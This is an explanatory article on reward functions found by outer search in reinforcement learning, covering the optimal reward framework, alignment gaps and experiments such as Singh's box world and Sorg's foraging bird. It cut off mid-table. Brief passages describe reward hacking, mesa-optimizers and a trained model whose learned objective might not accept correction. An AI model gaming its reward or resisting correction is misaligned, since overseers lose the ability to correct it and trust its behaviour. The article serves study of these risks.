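# Alignment guarantees for reward functions found by an outer search

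## What does it mean for a search to produce a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, along with the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. Training changes the policy to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over time, usually with later rewards given less weight.

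Suppose a designer wants a robot to pick up empty cans in an office. The state consists of the robot's position, its battery level and its camera image, and the actions are moving, grasping and returning to the charger. The reward is 1 for each can put in the bin and 0 at every other step, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step of delay. Seen from the start, a can that reaches the bin on the third step is worth 0.9², or 0.81, and one that reaches it on the fifth is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Other things being equal, training therefore pushes the robot towards the nearer can. The designer doesn't program the robot's route, and specifies the goal only through the reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to states and actions.

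Usually a person writes that rule, trains an agent on it, watches what happens and rewrites it, which is slow. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) points out that a task's own measure of success is often too sparse to learn from. A robot hand that is rewarded only once the door is open may fumble for a very long time before it gets any reward. Designers therefore add denser rewards for signs of progress. But *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that these hand-made rewards invite reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in ways that lower what the designer meant the reward to stand for. For example, a robot that gets a point each time it lifts a can could lift the same can all day.

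When a search produces the reward function, the designer instead writes a measure for scoring trained robots, such as the number of cans in the bin after a simulated week. A program then proposes reward functions, trains a robot on each, and keeps those whose robots score best. The best one might give 0.3 for a can and 0.05 for entering a room the robot has not visited lately, a combination no one on the project had thought of.

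### The nested problem

The standard formulation comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, and later work still restates it with small changes:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

Here $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm, its memory and all its settings. $r_A$ is a candidate reward function, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidates the agent can use. $E$ is an environment, and $P(E)$ is a probability distribution over the environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well (for the can robot, perhaps a large collection of office floor plans). The angle brackets stand for a run in which agent $A$ spends a whole lifetime in $E$, learning from $r_A$. The run produces a history $h$, the record of everything the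 agent observed and did, and the fitness function $F$ turns that history into a single number. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs average over environments and over the chance events within a lifetime, and "arg max" selects the candidate with the highest average fitness.

This formula contains two searches, one inside the other. The inner loop searches for a good policy in one environment, with the reward function fixed. The outer loop searches for a good reward function. To evaluate one candidate, Singh and colleagues draw an environment, run the inner loop with a fresh agent for its full lifetime, and compute $F$. They repeat this for many environments and average the results. The agent learns from $r_A$ throughout its lifetime, and the outer loop uses $F$ only afterwards, to compare candidates. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation.

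Singh and colleagues require $\mathcal{R}_A$ to contain the fitness-based reward, the most direct translation of $F$ into a reward, so the optimal reward cannot do worse on expected fitness than rewarding fitness itself. This guarantee is weak because it holds for one agent and one distribution of environments, and it concerns the true maximum, which Singh and colleagues did not try to find, since the exact search is usually intractable. Evaluation time limits the search further. Li and colleagues estimate that each candidate takes hours of training in robotics and similar control tasks, and that a full search takes hundreds of hours. In practice, the search returns the best of the candidates it happened to try, according to a noisy estimate of average fitness.

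Which reward function wins can also depend on what $F$ scores. In Singh and colleagues' version, $F$ scores the agent's whole lifetime, including its poor early performance, so a reward that speeds up learning can beat one that leads to a better final policy. Li and colleagues write the problem as $R^* = \arg\max F(A(R))$, where $A(R)$ is the best policy that training reaches, and score only that policy.

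Outer searches differ mainly in how they get from past scores to new candidates, and there are four main kinds.

- Evolutionary methods, which Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, survey, keep a population of candidates, vary them at random and retain the fittest; a candidate can be a list of numbers that weight the terms of a reward or, in genetic programming, a small program.
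- Population-based training, the method of *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), trains many agents side by side and from time to time replaces a weak one with a copy of a strong one, whose settings it then perturbs.
- Meta-gradient methods, such as that of Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, make the reward a neural network and differentiate the outer score through the agent's own learning updates, which gives the direction in which to nudge the reward's parameters.
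- Language models can write the reward as code: in *Eureka* (2023) a model writes a batch of candidates, the system scores each one, and the best goes back into the prompt for the next round.

In population-based training, the inner and outer loops are less strictly nested, because a copied agent keeps the network weights it learned under earlier settings. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to a capture-the-flag video game. The inner loop maximised each agent's internal reward for game events, and the outer loop adjusted those rewards to raise the probability of winning.

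### From intention to behaviour

By now there are four different things that a person might loosely call the robot's goal.

- The intended goal is what the designers want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the office, that is tidy rooms and nobody disturbed.
- The outer objective is the measure by which the outer search scores a trained agent: cans in the bin after a simulated week. It is the $F$ of the formula.
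- The selected reward is the reward function that the search ends with and that the agent learns from: cans, plus a little for rooms not visited lately.
- The learned goal is what the trained agent in fact pursues, as shown by its behaviour in new situations. It could be cans. It could also be anything shiny and cylindrical.

The difference between the intended goal and the outer objective can be called the specification gap. For example, a count of the cans a robot collects doesn't measure whether it took half-full ones off people's desks. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that is scored in training on how closely it matches human driving. Many people roll through stop signs, so a car that does the same scores well, even though the law requires a full stop.

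The selection gap, the difference between the outer objective and the selected reward, is unusual because it is deliberate. The search keeps whatever reward produces agents that score well on the outer objective, even if the reward barely resembles that objective. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the best reward favoured opening boxes, although fitness counted only food eaten.

The last gap, the learning gap, is between the selected reward and the learned goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for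 either, and its training rewards do not determine which.

The same work supplied the usual names for alignment problems. Hubinger and colleagues call the process that searches for a model the "base optimizer" and its selection criterion the "base objective". Sometimes the resulting model also runs a search, for instance over possible plans, and picks those that do well by some objective represented inside it. Such a model is a "mesa-optimizer" (from a Greek word for "below"), and its criterion is the "mesa-objective". The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

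For an agent that learns from a handwritten reward, outer and inner alignment are enough to describe the alignment problem. A search over rewards adds another step, which introduces the selection gap. This gap is an outer alignment problem if one treats the reinforcement learning algorithm as the base optimizer, and an inner alignment problem if one treats the outer search as the base optimizer.

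A learned goal is also a looser concept than a mesa-objective, since it does not presuppose any search inside the agent. It is closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which an ideal observer would infer from the system's behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. Their example is a bottle cap, whose behavioural objective is to behave like a bottle cap. So saying that an agent has a learned goal is informative only where its behaviour is coherent enough to predict what it will do next.

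### What "guarantee" can mean

Claims that go by the name of guarantee differ a great deal in strength, depending on which policies and which situations they cover.

The most demanding claim covers every policy. It would state that, whatever the agent ends up doing, its return under the selected reward tracks its score on the outer objective to within a known error. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper on language models that learn from their own judgements, explains why a bound estimated from sampled data that holds with high probability for one policy chosen in advance is not enough if training could end at any of many policies. To keep the total probability of failure below ρ across $N$ policies, one can require each bound to fail with probability at most ρ/$N$, which makes every bound wider. An outer search needs these wider bounds, or fresh tests, because it uses the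 scores to pick its winner.

Other results concern only optimal policies. The best known is about potential-based shaping, which adds to the reward a discounted difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state, s is the current state and s′ the next. This can speed up learning and provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Singh and colleagues object that this is of limited use for agents that never become optimal, because their lives are too short or because they cannot sense what they would need to. Most trained agents are probably in this position. A reward that persistently changes behaviour can be better for such agents, but potential-based shaping by design cannot provide one.

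Statistical learning theory mostly provides guarantees about averages. A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee states that, with high probability, a model's average loss on new examples will be close to the lowest achievable by any model in its class. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua stress that this requires the new examples to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the loss to be the same. For a reward function found by search, the corresponding guarantee would be about the average score on environments like those in the search, and would not establish that the score measures the right thing.

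A good average also does not rule out rare failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two driving models, one of which predicts ordinary driving on wide roads better but handles rare hazards worse. That model can have the lower average loss and still be catastrophically worse. In a made-up example, each trip counts as a success or a failure, and a hazard comes up once in 10,000 trips. A car that crashes at every hazard adds only 0.0001 to its failure rate. If it also fails one fewer ordinary trip in every thousand, its overall failure rate is well below that of a car that handles every hazard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to make hazards a separate requirement, with its own test distribution and threshold, so that better lane-keeping cannot make up for a crash.

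Much of the theory states its results in terms of regret, the amount by which a policy's score falls short of the best achievable score. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that regret does not separate beneficial from harmful performance. Suppose a score of zero represents an office with no robot. A policy that scores 6 when the best achievable score is 10 has a regret of 4 and does a fair amount of good. A policy that scores −1 when the best achievable score is 3 has the same regret, but the office would be better off without the robot.

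None of these claims automatically carries over from one link of the chain to the next. Suppose someone proves that the can robot will, on average, bin at least 90 cans a week in offices like the simulated ones. The proof concerns the outer objective, which still doesn't account for the half-full cans on people's desks, and the bound doesn't cover a building full of shiny thermos flasks. For the learning gap, Hubinger and colleagues argue that safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer. Even if an agent directly optimising the base objective would accept correction, training on that objective can produce a model whose own objective would not lead it to do so.

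Guarantees can be combined only if they are of compatible kinds. Suppose all the scores are on one scale and, for every policy, the intended value differs from the outer objective by at most ε₁, and the outer objective differs from the return under the selected reward by at most ε₂. Then a policy whose return under the selected reward is within ε₃ of the best has an intended value within 2(ε₁ + ε₂) + ε₃ of the best, in the environments where all the bounds hold. The main difficulty is bounding ε₂. A search over rewards is worth running because the reward that trains the best agent can be quite unlike the objective, so there is no general reason to expect ε₂ to be small. A theorem about optimal policies can replace the ε₂ bound only if the agent actually reaches an optimal policy.

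## Why does the best reward for an agent differ from the objective it serves?

A designer could use the outer objective itself as the reward. If that reward is among the candidates, the best candidate can do no worse than it. Why the best candidate often does better is harder to explain, because an agent with limited ability to maximise the designer's objective will generally have limited ability to maximise other things too, as Sorg's doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) points out.

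The search scores the behaviour that an agent learns, and the reward is only an input to that learning. If the can robot could find the best policy for any reward, no reward would lead it to collect more cans than a reward of 1 per can. But suppose the robot can plan only three moves ahead and the nearest can is six moves away. Every plan it can consider is worth 0, so it wanders at random. Adding a small reward for entering rooms it has not visited lately makes some plans better than others, and the robot gets within three moves of a can sooner. The new reward describes what the designer wants less accurately, but the robot collects more cans with it.

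So a searched reward can only beat the outer objective if the agent is limited in some way. It may plan too few steps ahead, forget or fail to see things, work from a wrong model of its environment, or have too little time to learn. Such agents are called bounded agents.

### Paying for open boxes

Singh and colleagues searched for reward functions in a simulated 6 by 6 grid with a box in two of its corners. A closed box always holds food. When the agent opens a box, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat only during that step. The box is then fully open and the food has escaped. At each later step, the box closes with probability 0.1. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats in its life.

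The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The candidate rewards could depend on the state of the two boxes and on whether the agent had just eaten ("satiated") or not ("hungry"), but not on its location. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 of them under two conditions. In the first, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes held food throughout. In the second, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness.

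The table compares the best reward function in each condition with the best fitness-based one. The fitness-based function could take only two values, a higher one when the agent had just eaten and a lower one otherwise.

| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: best fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: best fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated | both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
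| Satiated | one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry | both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward favors opening boxes. With food throughout, a hungry agent gets a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 when it has just opened a box, before it has eaten anything. With food only in the second half of the agent's life, opening a box reduces the penalty from −0.05 to −0.01. An agent with this reward spends the first half of its life opening empty boxes, so it has already learned to go to them when the food arrives. An agent with the fitness-based reward starts to learn the link between boxes and food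 only in the second half.

The best reward also led to a better routine. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the walk between the boxes is usually shorter than that, so an agent can eat more by running back and forth between them. Agents with the best reward did this, while those with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed at one box until it closed. Some other candidates made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents ate less because they didn't stop to eat after opening a box.

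Singh and colleagues used the best fitness-based reward as their baseline, and it gives a hungry agent a slightly negative number. Changing that number to 0 would leave the optimal policies as they are, yet they found that fitness-based rewards with 0 for hunger did far worse. This is probably because the agent's estimates start near 0, so a small penalty soon makes everything it has tried look worse than what it hasn't tried, and it explores. A search over rewards therefore adapts to quirks of the learning algorithm as well as to the task.

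An earlier paper on the same framework, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), shows how finely a reward can balance hunger against thirst. Fitness counted only the time steps when the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 candidate rewards gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Under some of the other rewards, agents avoided thirst far more of the time but did not eat often enough.

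### Fitting the reward to the limit

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tied these gains to particular limits on the agent. They distinguish six types of agent, according to how the designer chooses the agent's other settings and whether the reward is the designer's own or found by search. The settings can be conventional, the best that the available computing allows, or (in principle) the best of all. They mainly claim that, in many environments, the best agent with a searched reward does strictly better than the best agent with the designer's reward within the same computing limits. Finding the best settings within those limits is usually intractable, so the experiments compare agents with conventional settings. They therefore don't show how much of the gain better settings would have brought without a change of reward.

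In the first experiment a simulated bird forages on a 3 by 3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of another. The outer objective is worms eaten per step. The bird sees everything, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, from 0 to 9. The candidate rewards are weighted sums of two terms. One is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is a novelty term,

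$$\phi_c = 1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 for an action the bird has just repeated and approaches 1 for one it has not taken in a long time.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth. At depth 0, the bird moves at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more, it can always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, so the designer's own reward is optimal. At depths in between, the searched reward helped a great deal, and in some cases the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps deeper with the designer's reward.

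In the second experiment, the bird could now detect the worm only when standing on it, though it could still plan any number of steps ahead. With the designer's own reward, it earned 0.0000086 per step, or fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, while moving at random earned 0.0060. The bird did worse than chance because it treated what it could see as the whole state of the world. Its model kept predicting food where it had found food before, so it kept going back there.

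The best reward found in the search gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With it the bird earned 0.0745 per step, nearly two thirds of the 0.1153 earned by an unbounded agent that kept track of where the worm could still be. In Singh and colleagues' version of this experiment, where each life lasted 10,000 steps, a bird with the same weights ate about 409 worms per life, against 61 for one that moved at random and 1 for one with the fitness-based reward. The bird's model was as wrong as before, but the novelty term was now large enough to outweigh the model's false predictions.

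In a third experiment, the bird had a different limitation and the search found a different reward. The middle of the grid was a dark room of two squares that the bird could not tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, expecting sometimes to come out on the other, and earned 0.0138 per step. The best reward put a weight of −0.963 on a term for recent errors in the bird's model. With it, the bird took the long way around the room and earned 0.0895 per step. Sorg observes that walking through the room would be best, so the searched reward trained the bird to do something an ideal agent would not.

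These are toy worlds, but the same effect appears in the training of language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns from a second model that predicts human preferences. Developers usually judge such a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks pairs of outputs correctly. The paper proves that even with a perfectly accurate reward model, learning is slow if all the outputs that the language model is likely to produce get nearly equal scores. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the reward over the language model's own outputs, so other things being equal, a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold.

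The best reward model therefore depends on the language model being trained, because a reward model can give clearly different rewards to the likely outputs of one language model but not to those of another. The proofs that compare reward models assume a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with their conclusions. In some cases, a proxy reward gave better results than the true reward.

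### What happens when the limits go

Sorg, Singh and Lewis conjecture that the benefit of a searched reward shrinks as the designer's choice of agents widens, and disappears for an unbounded agent. As printed, the conjecture compares the best agent available to the designer with the unbounded one, both with searched rewards. But their reason, that an unbounded agent can already maximise the designer's own reward, applies to a comparison between unbounded agents with and without a searched reward. Sorg uses this second comparison in the thesis, where the conjecture follows from the definitions. How fast the benefit shrinks before that limit is an empirical question. In the planning experiment, it was largest at middle depths and zero at the shallowest and deepest.

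Not every limit calls for a reward that changes what is optimal. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), consider an agent that plans $H$ steps ahead and is perfect in every other respect. If the designer adds potential-based shaping with a state function $L$, nearly all the shaping terms cancel over a plan of $H$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)\right] = \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0).$$

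The last term is the same for every plan that starts from $s_0$, so the shaping in effect adds an estimate of the value of the plan's final state. If $L$ is the true optimal value of each state, the estimate accounts exactly for the reward available beyond the agent's horizon. A more general reward can then do no better, but finding the optimal values amounts to solving the original problem.

Most practical planners, however, also estimate the value of their plans from a limited number of random samples. This causes errors all along the plan, which a correction at its end cannot fully repair. Sorg, Singh and Lewis found that general rewards could outperform the best shaping reward in such planners. This matters for alignment because a general reward may change which policies are optimal for a later, stronger agent, whereas a shaping reward leaves them unchanged for any agent.

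Searching for a reward also takes computing time that the agent could have used for planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates two claims. "Weak mitigation" means that the agent does better with some other reward than with the designer's own, regardless of how much computation it takes to find that reward. All the results above show weak mitigation. "Strong mitigation" means that an agent that uses part of a fixed computing budget to improve its reward does better than one that uses the whole budget to plan with the designer's reward.

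To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues built agents in which one part adjusts the reward while the agent is running and another plans with the current reward. In a small foraging world, these nested agents did better than a conventional agent when they had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time the conventional agent did better, and at a planning depth of 11 it acted optimally. In larger foraging worlds, with a more sophisticated planner and an accurate model of the world, the crossover came at about 8 milliseconds. When the agents had to learn the model themselves, the nested ones did better at every time budget tested. They also did better at the board game Othello when given equal time, although with the same planning settings the nested agent could need nearly twice as long per move.

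The crossovers are to be expected if the boundedness conjecture is true. A nested agent also keeps refitting its reward, unlike a designer who runs the search once and keeps the result.

### Rewards that outlive the limit

If the best reward compensates for an agent's weakness, it may misdirect an agent that no longer has that weakness. The usual worry about proxy rewards is different. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models a designer whose preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent has to optimise an approximation. In the optimal reward framework, the designer can have a perfect outer objective and still end up with a reward that departs from it, because the departure helps that particular agent.

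Sorg, Singh and Lewis searched for a new reward at each planning depth, so their planning experiment does not show how a reward found for a bird that plans three steps ahead would affect one that plans nine steps ahead.

In an experiment in Sorg's thesis, an agent lives on a grid with worms in one corner and fish in another, and it can catch fish only if it brings a worm as bait. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Fishing yields more value in the long run but takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward for lives of different lengths, up to 50,000 steps. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit from it. The best reward in this range strongly favoured worms and strongly penalised fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward favoured fish and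 penalised eating worms.

Sorg then compared agents with the rewards found for 25,000 and 26,000 steps. The first agent soon began eating worms at a steady rate. The second agent earned little while it learned to fish, but it overtook the first by step 26,000 and kept earning faster. An agent that maximised the first reward perfectly would never fish, however long it lived. The experiment changed only the time available, so it doesn't show what effect a better planner or a better model of the world would have.

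An illustrative calculation, not taken from the papers, shows how the nearly blind bird's incentives might look to a stronger agent. Suppose an agent repeats a loop of $L$ distinct moves, so that it last made each move $L$ steps ago. With the weights from the search, it then receives a novelty reward of $0.989 \times (1 - 1/L)$ per step. That is about 0.940 for a loop of 20 moves and 0.964 for a loop of 40, so doubling the loop adds about 0.025 per step. Eating every 8 steps, slightly more often than the unbounded agent managed, adds 0.147/8, or about 0.018 per step. Doubling the loop therefore adds more reward than eating at close to the best possible rate. This does not prove that the two incentives conflict, since an agent may eat along the way.

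The bird in the experiment could not have exploited this deliberately, because it planned as if its own moves would not change the current novelty values. A planner that foresaw those changes could seek out long loops. On a grid this small, a loop of 40 distinct moves would have to include many steps into walls, which count as novel like any other action.

Other searched rewards should remain more suitable when the agent changes. In the dark room, the main penalty was for errors in the bird's model. A bird with an accurate model would make few such errors, so the penalty would mostly vanish when it was no longer needed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis also trained a simulated two-link arm to swing its tip above a line, and varied how finely the learner divided the arm's positions and speeds. Roughly the same reward, the height of the tip minus 0.1, worked best at every resolution. How much less suitable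 a reward becomes as the agent improves seems to depend on whether its extra terms shrink with that improvement, and on whether they encourage progress towards the outer objective.

A new option in the environment can have a similar effect to a stronger learner. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searched for rewards that would help agents solve simulated puzzles with keys, doors and boxes. The candidates added a reward for meeting four internal "needs": to see new views, pick things up, drop them, and open or close things. The winning candidate rewarded the first pickup, the first drop and the first use of a door or box in each attempt. On a puzzle not used in the search, agents with this reward learned better than agents with the task reward alone, though only 4 of 20 training runs solved it.

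Metoyer then took one of the puzzles from the search and, without changing the learning algorithm, gave the agent a single extra action. This action reset all four needs at once, which gave the agent the whole reward for meeting them. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with the task reward alone. After a reset, pickups, drops and doors earned no more reward for the rest of the attempt, so the agent lost the guidance that the search had selected.

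## How are reward functions evolved, and what have the searches found?

Singh and colleagues could test 54,000 reward functions because each was a short list of numbers and their grid world took little compute to simulate. Ten weights with ten possible values each would give ten billion candidates, and testing each one would require training an agent from scratch. An evolutionary search tries a tiny fraction of them and uses the scores so far to choose what to try next.

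### One generation

The can robot's reward could come from a simple genetic algorithm like the one Mitchell and Forrest describe in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993). The search could go as follows, with made-up numbers.

1. The designer writes the reward as a weighted sum of four terms, for cans binned, rooms not visited lately, collisions and battery use. A candidate is then a list of four weights, and the first population is 50 random lists.
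2. A fresh robot learns from each candidate for two hours of computing time.
3. The program runs each trained robot through several simulated weeks and averages the number of cans in the bin.
4. It discards the 25 candidates whose robots scored worst.
5. It makes 25 new candidates from the survivors. Mutation changes a weight slightly, say from 0.30 to 0.34, and crossover takes some weights from one parent and the rest from another.
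6. It trains robots on the new candidates, and the cycle starts again.

Forty generations take about 1,000 training runs, or 2,000 hours of computing, nearly all of it spent on training. Shorter training reduces the computing time, but it can also change which reward wins, as it did in Sorg's fishing experiment.

A list of weights limits the search to terms that the designer thought of. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) instead evolved programs that compute the reward. In genetic programming, mutation replaces part of an expression and crossover swaps parts between two expressions. For example, "can + 0.05 × new room" could turn into "can × new room", which rewards the robot for a can only in a room it has not visited lately. According to *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang,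 2021), Niekum and colleagues aimed to replace Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search, which scales badly.

The winning program, like any reward found by search, need not resemble the outer objective. But people can read it, which is harder with a neural network.

### An inherited sense of what is good

The best-known early experiment used a neural network for the reward and had no written outer objective. Ackley and Littman (1991), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a population of agents in a grid world with food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two small networks. The evaluation network took in what the agent perceived and output a number for how good its situation was, using weights that stayed fixed for life. The action network chose the agent's moves and kept learning.

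After each move, the agent compared its new evaluation with the previous one. The learning rule made that move more likely in similar situations if the evaluation had risen, and less likely if it had fallen. Evolution thus set the reward from which the agent learned its behaviour. The reward was the change in a function of the state, much as in potential-based shaping, but there was no task reward to add it to.

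An agent's genome contained its evaluation weights and the starting weights of its action network. Agents with enough energy reproduced by copying their genome with mutations, or by mixing it with a neighbour's. A genome spread if the agents carrying it lived long enough to reproduce, and no program ranked the agents.

Mitchell and Forrest report that populations with both learning and evolution took the longest to die out, followed closely by those with learning alone, while those with evolution alone did far worse. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* that the original paper gave no learning rates, code or statistical tests. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each condition, with at most 2,000 steps per trial.

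| Condition | Mean survival of the population (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, neither learning nor evolution | 905 |
| Random walk | 864 |
| Evolution alone | 837 |

The original ranking still holds, but adding evolution to learning improves on learning alone by only about 6%. The cap on trial length may partly explain this, since evolution needs many generations and 12% of the populations with both evolution and learning were still alive when their trials ended. The comparison also doesn't isolate the evolved reward's contribution, because a genome passes on starting behaviour along with the evaluation network. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, mean survival rose to 1,277 steps, so changing the representation had about three times as much effect as inheritance.

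Ackley and Littman examined the evolved reward indirectly, by measuring how much the genes related to food varied across the population. In early generations, the genes for valuing nearby food were much the same in all agents, while those for the initial tendency to approach food varied. Later in the run, this pattern reversed. They explained this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps organisms alive until evolution makes the learned behaviour innate. Early agents had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if they valued it. Once agents approached food from birth, a worse evaluation network did them little harm, so selection no longer kept it accurate.

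Mitchell and Forrest caution that no one had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength. But if the explanation is right, an agent from late in the run could survive well even though its inherited reward had become a poor guide to survival. The problem would not show in its score until the agent had to learn something new.

### Weights for simulated bodies

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) has an explicit outer objective. The researchers searched for reward weights for four standard control tasks: making an ant-like body, a two-legged walker and a humanoid travel, and making a humanoid stand up. Each task already had a handwritten reward that combined progress, effort, staying alive and, except for the walker, impact. The search changed only the weights. Faust and colleagues call it evolutionary, but a statistical model of the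 scores so far picks the next weights to try, without any mutation.

Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time, and scored each agent over 50 runs. Agents using soft actor-critic (SAC) trained for 2 million steps each, so a full search could take 2 billion steps. Humanoid agents using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the study's other learning algorithm, needed about 158 million steps each, or 158 billion for a full search.

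The gain was largest for the travelling humanoid, where the reward search beat a search over learning settings, such as the learning rate, by 489% with SAC and distance as the outer objective. Gains on the simpler tasks were relatively small. With PPO, the reward search did better only on the walker and the travelling humanoid.

The selected weights for that humanoid, with distance as the outer objective, were as follows.

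| Term in the reward | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.909 | 0.194 |
| Effort (a cost) | 0.991 | 0.491 |
| Impact (a cost) | 0.340 | 0.844 |
| Staying alive | 0.060 | 0.047 |

Neither reward matches the outer objective, which counts only distance, and the two also differ a lot from each other. Relative to speed, the PPO weights penalize impact about twelve times as heavily as the SAC weights do. Perhaps the two algorithms need different rewards, or perhaps many combinations of weights work about equally well and each search settled on one more or less by chance. Faust and colleagues list the weights without analysing them, and one set of weights per search isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

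They did check the trained agents. For each task, they ran one search on a simple measure (distance or height) and another on the total of the standard handwritten reward, then scored each search's agents on the other's objective. The results were mostly similar. They also watched videos of the agents. When the outer objective was height for the humanoid that had to stand up, the best agents only rose to a crouch. When it was the standard total, an SAC agent stood up fully but then kept falling over and getting up again. Presumably the designers wanted a humanoid that stands up and stays up, so these are failures of the outer objective or of the training, and a person had to watch the agents to find them because the scores did not reveal them.

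### Three goals in Pong

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle to hit a ball back and forth. Muszyński and colleagues searched for a reward function for each of three outer objectives: winning points, losing points, and "cooperating" by making each point last as long as possible. The reward at each step was 0 or 1, depending only on whether the ball was past the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, or past the agent's own paddle, so there were eight possible reward functions. After every million steps of training, the search tested the agents for 100,000 steps, dropped the worst reward function for each objective and added untried ones, eventually trying all eight.

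Unusually, Muszyński and colleagues also trained agents on the full set of eight rewards, so readers can check what the search selected. The table gives averages over eight tests, run between 2 million and 9 million training steps.

| Ball past opponent | Ball in play | Ball past agent | Points won | Points lost | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 337 | 495 | 122 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 180 | 370 | 187 |
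| 0 | 1 | 0 | 86 | 466 | 187 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,349 | 74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1,321 | 76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1,231 | 84 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,342 | 75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1,366 | 73 |

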